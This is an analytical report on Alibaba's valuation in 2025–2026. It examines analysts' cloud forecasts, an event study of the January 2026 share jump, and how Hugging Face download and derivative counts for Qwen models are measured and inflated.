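Small differences in assumed growth lead to large differences in projected revenue over a decade. In August, Tam and Yang (2025) assumed in *Is the market still overlooking Alibaba's AI potential?* that cloud revenue would grow by 21% a year, making it 6.7 times as large after ten years. The cloud business then accounted for 21% of their fair value of $156. In September, Tam raised the growth assumption to 31% a year, or 14.9 times over ten years. By late November, Tam (2025) had lowered it to 29%, or 12.8 times, with a fair value of $258, in *Alibaba Earnings*. That cut of two percentage points reduced projected cloud revenue in the tenth year by about 14%.

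Nobody can forecast a cloud market ten years ahead to within two points, and Tam acknowledged the difficulty by giving Alibaba a "High" uncertainty rating. Under that rating, Morningstar would give the shares five stars only below $154.80, a 40% discount to its fair value estimate. Morningstar changed the estimate again later in 2026, to $241, after concluding that a state-led programme of data centres might take revenue from Alibaba's cloud.

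### What the September quarter showed

The latest accounts available to investors in January covered the three months to September 2025 and included figures that both sides could cite. Cloud revenue rose by 34% to 39.8 billion yuan, while adjusted EBITA for the whole group fell by 78% to 9.1 billion yuan, according to Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results and Interim Results* (2025).

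| Adjusted EBITA, billion yuan | Sept. quarter 2024 | Sept. quarter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese e-commerce, including delivery | 44.3 | 10.5 | −33.8 |
| International e-commerce | −2.9 | 0.2 | +3.1 |
| Cloud | 2.7 | 3.6 | +0.9 |
| All other businesses | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.5 |
| Central costs and adjustments | −1.7 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Group | 40.6 | 9.1 | −31.5 |

Chinese e-commerce lost more profit than the group as a whole did. The 78% fall in profit came mostly from spending on cheap meal deliveries rather than from Alibaba's AI strategy. Sales and marketing costs, which include much of the spending to attract delivery customers, more than doubled from 32.5 billion yuan to 66.5 billion.

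The effect of AI is clearer in the cash figures. Capital expenditure was 31.5 billion yuan in the quarter, and free cash flow went from an inflow of 13.7 billion a year earlier to an outflow of 21.8 billion. Alibaba attributed the change to both delivery and cloud infrastructure.

Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34%, but revenue from outside customers grew by 29%, so sales to Alibaba's own businesses raised the overall growth rate. The division's adjusted EBITA was about 9% of revenue, almost the same as a year before.

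### The argument about retail

Sceptics had worried about retail since at least the summer of 2025, when Alibaba, Meituan and JD.com were using large subsidies to compete for delivery customers. Fortune (2025) reported that at least four brokers, including Goldman Sachs and HSBC, cut their price targets between late June and mid-July. Luo Jing, an investment director at Value Partners in Hong Kong, warned that the price war could last longer than expected because all three companies had more cash than in earlier rounds.

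A second problem by January was weak consumer spending in China. Growth in online retail sales had slowed to 3% in October and November. Analysts expected a similar slowdown in customer management revenue, the fees that merchants pay Alibaba for advertising and other services. This revenue had grown by 10% in the September quarter, and Morgan Stanley forecast growth of about 3% for the December quarter. Alibaba depends on these fees to pay for nearly everything else, so the slowdown mattered even to investors who cared only about AI.

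Morgan Stanley cut its price target to $180 and its profit forecasts for the years to March 2026 and March 2027 by 7% and 15%, but kept its Overweight rating. Wallstreetcn reported that the bank expected Alibaba's quarterly delivery loss to narrow from 35 billion yuan to 23 billion. Tam reported that Alibaba had kept a promise to halve its loss per order by October. An optimist could therefore treat the worst of the retail losses as temporary.

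Tam was less relaxed about the longer term. In an August note, Tam predicted that the subsidy war would end before the year to March 2028, but did not expect profit from Chinese e-commerce and local services to return to its earlier level. In CMB's valuation, a permanent 10% reduction in e-commerce profit would lower the value of each ADS by $8.85, about as much as losing 11% of the cloud business.

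*Alibaba Could Post Underwhelming 3Q Results* (Chau, 2026) describes a typical mix of views at the Singaporean broker UOB Kay Hian. Its analysts were bullish on the cloud business, forecasting 36% growth, but only cautiously optimistic about shopping. They expected the group's quarterly profit to fall by 45% but still recommended buying the shares.

### The argument about AI

Few of these analysts doubted that demand for AI was growing, but they made different assumptions about how profitable that demand would be and how much Alibaba would have to spend first.

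The sceptics' best argument is the cloud business's thin margin. At the September quarter's rate, the business would make about 14 billion yuan a year, less than 4% of the 380 billion that Alibaba had pledged to invest. A 10% return on that investment would require 38 billion a year. The Chinese broker Shenwan Hongyuan, which recommended the shares, acknowledged that margins were well below those of foreign cloud companies. It expected Alibaba's own chips, and the chance to use them in its own businesses, to raise margins in the long term, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Shen Wan Hongyuan*.

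Competition could prevent that, because ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, was selling access to models at low prices. Shenwan Hongyuan replied that selling access was still a small market and that large companies wanted a full range of services, which Alibaba was better placed to offer. That is reasonable, but it implies that Alibaba would profit more from ordinary cloud services than from the models themselves.

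Alibaba's management saw little danger of building too much. Wu said in November that the 380 billion yuan "might be on the small side" and that AI capacity would remain scarce for three years. TMTPost's *Alibaba Shares Dip Despite Stronger AI-Driven Cloud Sales for September Quarter* noted that Joe Tsai had warned earlier in 2025 that American technology companies might be overbuilding. Both could be right, since Chinese companies had fewer chips, but a shortage today is weak evidence of whether equipment will earn back its cost over several years.

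Catherine Lim and Jason Zhu of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that higher capital expenditure would probably force Alibaba to reduce dividends and share buybacks. On 16 January, Dolphin Research's *Qwen* (2026) compared the shopping sites' quarterly profit of about 50 billion yuan with delivery losses of more than 20 billion and capital expenditure of more than 30 billion. That left nothing to cover the expected December-quarter loss of about 10 billion in the division that included the Qwen app. Alibaba could afford this for some time because it held 574 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments, though it also had debts.

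The sum-of-the-parts method can make such losses hard to see. Morgan Stanley attributed the growing loss in "all other businesses" partly to the cost of training models. CMB valued that same division at one times its sales, which added $14.90 per ADS to its target, even though it expected the division to lose 5 billion yuan in a single quarter. An analyst who values the cloud and the other businesses on sales can include revenue from the customers a free model attracts and leave out the cost of training it.

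### What open release contributed to the valuations

None of these analysts put a separate value on Alibaba's open models. CMB did not mention them, and Barclays, Jefferies, CITIC and UOB Kay Hian based their cases on AI demand, cloud growth or Alibaba's range of technology, according to published accounts of their notes. Analysts could have given much of the same praise to a company with excellent closed models and the same cloud business.

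Morningstar (2025) came closest to connecting free models with the value of Alibaba's shares. In February 2025 it raised its fair value estimate by 28% to $128, partly because Alibaba's customers were adopting Qwen and DeepSeek. It expected them to buy computing power, storage, access to models and technical help, and these AI services to improve the cloud business's margin. Tsai makes the same argument, but because Morningstar included DeepSeek, only part of the benefit it expected depended on Qwen being open.

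Tam mentioned open models in several later notes. On 9 September 2025, Tam described them as a source of new demand from companies building tools on Alibaba's models. Later that month, Tam listed their wide use as one of several supports for cloud growth, alongside overseas data centres and better chips. In November, Tam wrote that "third-party data" supported the optimistic view of the cloud, and cited more than 180,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, over twice as many as the next company had. Alibaba had published the same count, with the same date and comparison, in its results the day before, so the figure was not much of an independent check, even though the models were on an outside website.

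In practice, open release could raise these valuations only by raising the cloud revenue forecast or the multiple that analysts apply to it. If openness raised cloud growth in CMB's model from 28% to 30% for two years, it would add about $2.50 per ADS to the valuation. To support a 10% rise from $151, or about $15, CMB would have had to forecast 19% more cloud revenue or raise its multiple from 7.5 to 8.9 times sales.

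## What moved the share price, and whether analysts re-rated the stock

Alibaba's New York shares rose 10.17% on Monday 12 January 2026 to close at $166.31, according to Ballesteros (2026), in *Alibaba (BABA) Ends 11% Higher, Mirrors Chinese Market*. The rise added just over $15 to each ADS and about $36 billion to the company's value. The South China Morning Post and Benzinga linked it to Qwen's downloads, but Alibaba was in the news for several other reasons that week, and Chinese shares were rising generally.

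### Eight trading days in January

Dow Jones Newswires' *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026) reports a 13.33% gain over the three trading days to 12 January, so the shares must have closed at about $146.75 on 7 January ($166.31 ÷ 1.1333). Most of the other closes in the table are calculated the same way from a reported price and percentage change. Google Finance's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd* gives the last two directly.

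| Date | Close | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 7 January | $146.75 | −2.6% |
| Thursday 8 January | $154.47 | +5.3% |
| Friday 9 January | $150.96 | −2.3% |
| Monday 12 January | $166.31 | +10.2% |
| Tuesday 13 January | $167.01 | +0.4% |
| Wednesday 14 January | about $170.20 | +1.9% |
| Thursday 15 January | $170.93 | +0.4% |
| Friday 16 January | $165.40 | −3.2% |

The three-day gain includes a 5.3% rise on Thursday 8 January. The shares fell the next day, when AIBase published its download figures.

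### Other reasons to buy Alibaba that week

Thursday's rise followed reports that China might soon allow limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Benzinga's *Alibaba Steps Up AI Race With Potential Nvidia Mega Order* (2026). Alibaba could not install AI servers fast enough to meet its orders, so a new supply of chips would have helped its cloud business. Bloomberg reported on Friday that Alibaba had privately told Nvidia it was interested in more than 200,000 H200s. The chip news does not fully explain even Thursday's rise, because Baidu, which also sells AI cloud services, fell 3.9% that day (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

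On Friday 9 January China's top antitrust body announced an investigation into competition in food delivery. Cheng (2026), in *China launches antitrust review of food delivery sector*, reported that officials would inspect companies, interview staff and survey merchants, couriers and customers about price wars and heavy subsidies. Alibaba, one of the companies concerned, had begun a 50 billion yuan subsidy campaign in July 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Tightens Scrutiny of Food Delivery Giants Amid Price Wars* (2026). Its shareholders hoped the government would force a truce that the companies had been unable to reach themselves, although an antitrust inquiry would normally worry investors.

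The news came out after Hong Kong had closed for the weekend, so investors there first reacted on Monday. Meituan, the market leader in food delivery, rose as much as 8% during the day, Alibaba as much as 5.4% and JD.com more than 2%, according to Yu in *Meituan, Alibaba shares jump as China seeks to curb price wars*. Investors in New York could have reacted on Friday, but Alibaba's shares fell there that day.

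The rest of the Chinese market also rose on Monday. RTHK's *Hang Seng Index races up as mainland stocks hit high* (2026) reported that the Shanghai market reached its highest level since July 2015 and that an index of Chinese cloud-computing and data companies jumped 7.8%. HSBC's analysts expected recent fundraising and stock-market listings by AI companies to lift valuations across the industry. Yu also mentioned a report that DeepSeek would release a new model within weeks. RTHK's *HK stocks up amid tariff threat fallout for mainland* (2026) reported that the well-known chip company GigaDevice rose 37.5% on its Hong Kong debut, but that was on Tuesday, too late to affect Monday's prices.

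If anything, analysts had become less optimistic about the stock. Morgan Stanley and Jefferies both lowered their price targets on Thursday, and Asianet Newsable reported the cuts alongside a 2.5% fall in the shares in premarket trading on Friday.

Financial writers differed on which of these causes explained Monday's jump. Ballesteros put the currency first, writing that a feud between President Trump and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had weakened the dollar, and that money was moving into Chinese shares as the yuan rose. Ballesteros added that Qwen's downloads "also supported" the rally. Tenebruso (2026), in *Why Alibaba Stock Soared Today*, credited the downloads and the delivery inquiry. None of these writers tried to measure how much each cause contributed.

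### An event study of 12 January

Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a share's movement came from news about the company itself. They predict what the share would have done given how the market moved, then subtract that prediction from what it actually did. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α (alpha) is its usual daily drift, which is small enough to ignore for a single day. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of trading before the event.

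The Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in the United States, rose 4.26% on 12 January (Internet Info Agency, 2026). If Alibaba usually moves one for one with this index, its abnormal return was 10.17 − 4.26, or about 5.9 percentage points, which is $8.90 of the $15.35 rise in its share price.

The answer depends on which β and which market are used. Published estimates of Alibaba's β vary widely. In autumn 2026 Google Finance gave 0.75 and TheScreener's *Alibaba Grp Sp ADR* (2026) gave 1.36, perhaps because they used different indices or periods. As an illustration, the table applies both values to the Golden Dragon index. It uses a β of 1 for every other comparison.

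| Comparison for 12 January | Predicted return | Alibaba's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | 0.2% | 10.0 points |
| Hang Seng Tech Index (Hong Kong) | 3.1% | 7.1 points |
| Golden Dragon, β of 0.75 | 3.2% | 7.0 points |
| Golden Dragon, β of 1 | 4.3% | 5.9 points |
| Golden Dragon, β of 1.36 | 5.8% | 4.4 points |
| Meituan (Hong Kong) | 6.3% | 3.9 points |
| Chinese cloud and data companies | 7.8% | 2.4 points |

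The Golden Dragon index is a better benchmark for Alibaba's jump than the S&P 500, because investors were buying Chinese stocks that day. CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street lifts to records after shaking off Trump Fed feud worries* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 rose only 0.2%, so a comparison with it would attribute nearly the whole jump to Alibaba itself. However, Alibaba belongs to the Golden Dragon index and so pushed it up. If Alibaba made up a tenth of the index, the other companies' shares rose by about 3.6% and Alibaba's abnormal return was closer to 6.6 points.

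Some other companies in the index rose nearly as much as Alibaba without any Qwen news. The video site Bilibili and the carmaker XPeng each rose more than 8%, and Baidu more than 6%. JD.com, which was also in the delivery price war, rose just over 4%, about the same as the index.

Meituan helps to separate the delivery news from the Qwen news, because it stood to gain from a truce but had no popular open model. It closed up 6.3% in Hong Kong, where the technology index rose 3.1% (Husna, 2026, *Hang Seng Jumps 1.4% at Finish*). Assuming a β of 1, Meituan's abnormal return was therefore 3.2 points. If the inquiry lifted Alibaba by as much, subtracting 3.2 from Alibaba's 5.9 points leaves 2.7 points, or about $4 per ADS, for Qwen and everything else specific to Alibaba.

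The assumption that the inquiry mattered equally to both companies is weak. Delivery is a much larger part of Meituan's business, so the news may have lifted Alibaba's shares less, and Qwen would then explain more of their rise. If the news lifted them half as much, 4.3 points would remain for Qwen. The trading hours also differ, because Hong Kong closes several hours before New York opens. In Hong Kong on Monday, where both companies' shares were trading, Alibaba's gain at its high for the day was smaller than Meituan's.

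Two days later, on 14 January, Meituan fell by about 4% while Alibaba rose 1.9%, according to Wallstreetcn. This supports the AI explanation a little, since investors who had bought Alibaba on Monday only because of delivery might have sold it along with Meituan. But investors could have kept Alibaba for its chips, the Qwen app or the cloud business, none of which depends on downloads of open models.

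### What a single day cannot show

A share also has abnormal returns on days without important news. Measured against the Golden Dragon index with a β of 1, Alibaba's was −1.1 points on 7 January, using figures from Wallstreetcn. It was +4.2 on 8 January and, using Wallstreetcn's index figures for the day, −1.0 on 9 January. A proper study would use months of data to measure how much the abnormal return usually varies. If its standard deviation was 2 points, Monday's 5.9 would be about three standard deviations from zero and unlikely to be due to chance. Something specific to Alibaba probably moved the shares on Monday, but this calculation can't identify what it was.

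The size of the jump also does not show whether investors were responding to Qwen or to the prospect of an end to the delivery war. In CMB International's valuation, about 10% more cloud revenue or 10% more e-commerce profit would each add $8.90 per ADS, so either could explain a rise of that size.

It is also hard to say when investors learned about the downloads. Hugging Face publishes its download counts, so anyone following Qwen closely could have seen the total approaching 700 million. The shares were up 4.4% shortly before New York opened on Monday, after the first press reports, and rose another 5.5% by the close. The later rise could have come from American investors reading about Qwen or from the general rush into Chinese shares.

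One day's return can't average out the effects of unrelated news. A more convincing test would average Alibaba's abnormal returns over many days on which Qwen passed a milestone, since unrelated news would help the stock on some days and hurt it on others, and would largely cancel out.

### The larger cloud budget that nobody had announced

On 14 January, Lahiri gave another explanation, writing that the shares had climbed about 14% in a week after Alibaba "sharply increased" its capital expenditure budget for the cloud. The shares did rise 13.8% between the closes of 7 and 13 January, but the cause is doubtful. Lahiri attributed the explanation to Futunn, a financial news site, and gave neither the size of the new budget nor the date Alibaba approved it.

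Eddie Wu said in November that 380 billion yuan might be too little, but he did not announce a new budget. LatePost did not report that Alibaba was considering a larger sum until 29 January, two weeks after Lahiri's article. Alibaba's shares fell 0.7% in New York that day, according to Wallstreetcn. Futunn may have heard about the discussions early, or it may have repeated Wu's remark in stronger language. Either way, the claim is poor evidence that a spending decision caused the January rise.

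### Did analysts re-rate the stock?

Lahiri's claim that analysts were re-rating Alibaba is easier to check because brokers publish their price targets. The table lists the two cuts of 8 January, reported in Ahmed's *Morgan Stanley and Jefferies Cut Price Targets on Alibaba (BABA)* (2026), and changes by five other firms, taken from Benzinga's *Breaking Down Alibaba Gr Hldgs*. Benzinga published its list on 8 January but dated those five changes to about two months earlier.

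| Firm | When | Old target | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 8 January | $200 | $180 | −10.0% |
| Jefferies | 8 January | $231 | $225 | −2.6% |
| JPMorgan | About two months earlier | $240 | $230 | −4.2% |
| Bernstein | About two months earlier | $200 | $190 | −5.0% |
| Benchmark | About two months earlier | $195 | $195 | None |
| Barclays | About two months earlier | $190 | $195 | +2.6% |
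| Citigroup | About two months earlier | $218 | $225 | +3.2% |

Four firms lowered their price targets, two raised them and one left its target unchanged. The average target for the six firms on Benzinga's list, which leaves out Morgan Stanley, was $210, down 1.1%. All seven already recommended the shares, so none had a neutral or negative rating to upgrade in response to Qwen.

These changes came before the download news, so the notes published just after it are a better test of its effect. Jefferies kept its target at $225 on 14 January and Morgan Stanley kept its own at $180 on 15 January, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Morgan Stanley and Jefferies Stay Positive on Alibaba (BABA)*, even though both were enthusiastic about AI. Jefferies expected Alibaba to win most of the growth in China's AI cloud market, and Morgan Stanley thought the Qwen app could become an "all-in-one AI superapp".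 Morgan Stanley's target was 19% above the share price on 9 January but only 5% above it on 15 January, so by its estimate most of the expected gain had already happened.

The wider average of analysts' targets shows the same gap. Yahoo Finance's *Strong Analyst Confidence in Alibaba Group Holding (BABA)* (2026) gave a consensus target of $196.99 as of 12 January and said this was 31.5% above the share price. That percentage implies a share price of about $150, from before the jump. The target was 18% above Monday's close.

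When an analyst changes a price target and an earnings forecast together, the target alone doesn't show whether the stock was re-rated. Morgan Stanley cut its target by 10% and its profit forecast for the year to March 2027 by 15%, which raised the target's multiple of that year's profit by about 6% (0.90 ÷ 0.85 = 1.06). It cut its forecast for the year to March 2026 by only 7%, so the multiple of that year's profit fell by about 3%. This is the closest thing to a re-rating in the January notes, but it is small, its direction depends on the year used, and it happened before anyone reported the 700 million downloads.

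The claim appeared again in February, after Alibaba released Qwen3.5. An article on the trading platform Webull said the company's focus on open-source AI could lead analysts to "upgrade their outlook", and cited the same comment from HSBC's Charlene Liu about cloud demand.

### Why the price-to-earnings ratio misleads

Investors can re-rate a share even if analysts do not. The usual measure is the price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by the last twelve months' earnings per share. On 16 January, Google Finance listed Alibaba's ratio as 22.0 at a price of $165.40, which implies earnings of about $7.51 per ADS. Using the same earnings, the ratio was 20.1 on 9 January and 22.1 on 12 January.

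In that narrow sense investors did re-rate Alibaba on 12 January, but the same is true of any company whose share price rises between earnings reports. Investors may have expected higher future profits, either from the cloud business or from spending less to compete in delivery. If so, the ratio of the share price to expected earnings may not have changed.

By 9 October the shares had fallen by a third, from $165.40 on 16 January to $111.37, yet the price-to-earnings ratio had risen to 24.5. Earnings over the previous twelve months had dropped about 40%, to $4.54 per ADS. The ratio rose because earnings fell faster than the share price, not because investors were paying more for Alibaba's prospects. Had the shares stayed at $165.40, the ratio would have been 36. KrASIA's *Alibaba's cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill* reported that adjusted EBITA in the June quarter was 29.6% lower than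 a year before.

The valuation looks different when measured against sales, because Alibaba's sales kept growing. On 19 November, YCharts' *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd. (BABA)* (2026) showed the shares trading at 1.38 times sales, which implies about $62 of sales per ADS. January's price of $165.40 was 2.7 times that figure, and a somewhat higher multiple of the smaller sales at the time. Investors were therefore paying roughly half as much per dollar of sales in November as in January, a large downward re-rating for a company whose cloud business analysts value on sales.

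### The price after January

Alibaba's shares had lost their January gain by 27 February. Trading Economics' *Alibaba Stock Price Hits 16-week Low* (2025), a running log of the share's lows that includes no reasons for them, lists $145.46 for that day and $122.67 for 19 March, the lowest since August 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with 9 January |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | $145.46 | −3.6% |
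| 19 March | $122.67 | −18.7% |
| 3 June | $127.21 | −15.7% |
| 26 June | $94.81 | −37.2% |
| 7 July | $98.14 | −35.0% |
| 9 October | $111.37 | −26.2% |
| 10 November | $102.72 | −32.0% |
| 18 November | $84.37 | −44.1% |
| 23 November | $86.04 | −43.0% |

The shares did worse in June than in the spring. They closed at $127.21 on 3 June, according to FinancialContent's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd (NYSE:BABA) Stock Quote* (2026), and lost a quarter of their value by 26 June. The cause is unclear. Alibaba published no quarterly results in those weeks and did not report its weak June-quarter profit until August.

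The July recovery has a better-documented explanation. On 8 July the shares rose 12% in Hong Kong and were up 10.6% in New York by mid-morning, a jump about as large as January's. Feng (2026), in *Why Alibaba shares just scored their strongest gains in Hong Kong*, attributed the gains to optimism about revenue from AI and from T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design business. UBS and Jefferies also expected company-wide sales growth to reach 9% in the June quarter, up from 3% the quarter before. Investors were responding to revenue forecasts, which the January download figures had not provided.

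The shares fell again in November, mostly before Alibaba reported its results on 19 November. They closed at $102.72 on 10 November, according to *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Stock Price Down 1.2%* (Jones, 2026), and were down to $84.37 by 18 November. Investors may have been expecting bad results, though the timing alone cannot confirm that. A weak American market explains little of the fall, since TheScreener calculated on 20 November that Alibaba had underperformed the S&P 500 by 15% over four weeks.

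Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53%, but adjusted earnings per ADS were 8.10 yuan, 26.5% below the 11.03 yuan analysts had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alibaba Q2 2027* (2026). The article attributed the shortfall to spending on AI infrastructure, which also led to a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan. The shares were up 1.5% at midday on the day of the results, closed at $81.08 on the Friday and recovered to $86.04 on Monday 23 November. In January they had traded at almost twice that price, although the latest reported cloud growth was then only 34%.

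## What the download figures measure

The figure of 700 million downloads reported in January came from a counter that Hugging Face runs on its own servers. It counts requests for files, not the people or companies making them. Alibaba, Hugging Face and the press have since published totals of one, two and three billion, which cover different periods and websites. Qwen's first place among open models is much better established than any of these totals.

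### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for one file, by default config.json, a short text file that describes the model's design. Counting every file would exaggerate the total, because a large model's weights can fill dozens of files. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every web request for the counted file is recorded as a download. This includes HEAD requests, which retrieve details about a file without fetching it, so the count can rise even when nobody has transferred the weights.

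Loading a model in a program can also raise the download count. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a newly uploaded private model already had about 11 downloads. Hugging Face replied that loading the model with the standard command increased the counter. Hugging Face's demonstration tool used the same command.

According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, Hugging Face counts everything that one internet address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, to avoid counting one person several times. It describes no such merging in its rules for models.

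Automated testing adds many downloads. Many software teams run tests whenever a programmer changes the code, often on a fresh machine that has to download the model again. A team that runs 50 such tests a day would add more than 18,000 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads the same model once and copies it to 1,000 of its own servers would add one. In *The ATOM Report*, an independent study of about 1,500 open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) write that automated systems and repeated downloads particularly inflate the figures for small models. Developers may test their software on a small model in place of larger ones with the same design.

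The counter also excludes requests to models that Alibaba runs for paying customers and downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site. Cloud companies may store a copy of a popular model and serve many customers from it. The total overstates the number of users but omits some of the heaviest use.

In June 2026 a developer who saved Hugging Face's download counts every day noticed that some all-time totals were falling, which should be impossible. Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million downloads to 18.0 million in five days, according to the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4% over the same days. Hugging Face's staff called it a known issue they were working on.

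### From 700 million to three billion

Alibaba's results release put Qwen's total downloads at one billion by 21 January, less than two weeks after AIBase reported 700 million. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* repeated the figure a day later and credited it to Hugging Face. In August, Alibaba announced a total of three billion at almost the same time as Hugging Face published a report on the year so far.

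| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Qwen downloads | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | AIBase | 700 million | All time, on Hugging Face |
| 21 January | Alibaba | 1 billion | All time |
| March | Lambert and Brand | 942 million | Language models on Hugging Face since November 2023 |
| 14 August | Hugging Face | 2,045 million | 2026 only, on Hugging Face |
| 15 August | Alibaba | More than 3 billion | Outlets disagree |

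Lambert and Brand's data support the January figure of 700 million. Their "March" total runs to the first of that month, so subtracting February's 153.6 million downloads leaves about 789 million at the end of January. If January added about as many as December's 87.5 million, the total at the start of the year was roughly 700 million.

The figure of one billion downloads is harder to explain. Qwen would have needed 25 million downloads a day to reach it from 700 million in 12 days, but Hugging Face's own count for 2026 averages just under 10 million a day over seven months. Alibaba probably counted more models or more websites than AIBase did. Some counts include fewer models than others. Lambert and Brand, for example, leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning.

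Differences in counting method can affect download totals more than months of growth do. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) calculated in December that small Qwen2.5 models alone had more than 750 million downloads during 2025. That is more than AIBase reported a few weeks later for all Qwen models combined since 2023, although both used data from Hugging Face. One possible reason is that they handled sudden unexplained spikes differently. Lambert and Brand removed such spikes from their figures for the period before July 2025.

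Outlets gave incompatible descriptions of the three billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that Qwen had reached that total "in the past six months". Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, also gave six months and credited the number to Hugging Face's report. But according to The Next Web, the number came from an emailed statement by Alibaba. It was nearly 50% higher than Hugging Face's count. A China Daily article, republished as CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), described the number as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope.

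The three billion figure is much more plausible as a cumulative total than as a six-month one. Adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million for 2026 to the 700 million from before 2026 gives about 2.7 billion, and starting from Alibaba's one billion in January gives nearly 2.9 billion, so other websites would need to account for only a few hundred million. If all three billion downloads had come in six months, other websites would need to account for nearly a billion, and probably more, since Hugging Face's count covers a longer period. The difference between the two August totals therefore comes mainly from downloads before 2026, not from ModelScope.

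### Counting derivative models

When developers upload a derivative to Hugging Face, they can name its parent model in a tag. The number of derivatives counted depends on which tags are included.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Alibaba | More than 180,000 |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | More than 113,000, or over 200,000 with every model tagged Qwen |
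| August 2026 | Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | More than 300,000 |
| November 2026 | Hugging Face | More than 170,000 |

Hugging Face (2026) gave both March figures in its spring report. Alibaba probably used the wider count for its January claim, since the narrower one did not pass 170,000 until late in the year, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a summary of the autumn report.

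The narrower count has grown steadily. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, the count would rise from 151,448 in mid-August to between 171,000 and 174,000 by the end of November, which agrees with the autumn figure.

Alibaba's figure of 300,000 is harder to reproduce. Adding 210 models a day to the 200,000 that had the Qwen tag in March gives only about 232,000 by mid-August. Alibaba may have included derivatives on ModelScope, or the number of models with the Qwen tag may have grown faster than the narrower group. Either way, Alibaba's figure was about twice Hugging Face's.

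A derivative can also involve little work. Many are conversions to GGUF, a file format that lets people run models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54. If Hugging Face included them all in its total of 151,448, they make up about 19%. These conversions show that volunteers want to run Qwen at home, but they are not new products. Software may also have uploaded some of the derivatives. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (the folders that hold models, datasets and applications) on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网.

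Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in August. Qwen had 1.8 times as many as Google, its nearest rival, and 2.6 times as many as Meta.

### Small models account for most downloads

A few models receive most of the downloads on Hugging Face. In March, the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of those on the site, received 49.6% of downloads. About half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. By August, 85.6% had fewer than 200, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

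Most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters have received 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion have received 1%. Lambert and Brand's totals for 23 May 2026 show a similar pattern for Qwen.

| Qwen model | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 2 billion | 206.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5 billion | 175.0 million |
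| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 133.8 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 108.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 billion | 89.4 million |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 4.4 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 3.8 million |

The first of these models interprets images as well as text. Three of the top five belong to the Qwen2.5 generation of 2024. A developer with a working product built on an old model may have little reason to switch, and an automated test will keep requesting that model until someone edits the test.

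Hugging Face had 13 million registered users in 2025. Qwen's 2,045 million downloads in 2026 come to about 157 per registered user, including those who have never used a language model. People can download models without registering, but numbers this high are hard to reach without a lot of automation. The AI Wire gives an even more extreme example, the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is not from Alibaba. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family, but only 5,156 users had marked it as a favourite.

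To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised a relative adoption metric:

relative adoption = a model's downloads after a given number of days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after the same number of days

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model of its size had about 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B has a score of 4.8. A score above 1 means a model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age.

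Qwen's success on this measure extends to larger models. Its 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 8.8 after 60 days, and the 397-billion-parameter version scored 5.9 after 90 days. But two Chinese rivals of similar size to the latter, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, did better over 90 days, scoring 9.6 and 7.4. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek accounts for 47% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. This is the only size class in which Qwen has no clear lead, and most customers would need to rent servers to run models this large.

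### Better evidence of use

Training a model further takes more effort than downloading it, so new fine-tuned models are a better sign that developers have chosen Qwen. Lambert and Brand count only those with more than five downloads and exclude format conversions such as GGUF. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11%. All Chinese companies together had 70%, so Qwen accounted for nearly all of China's share.

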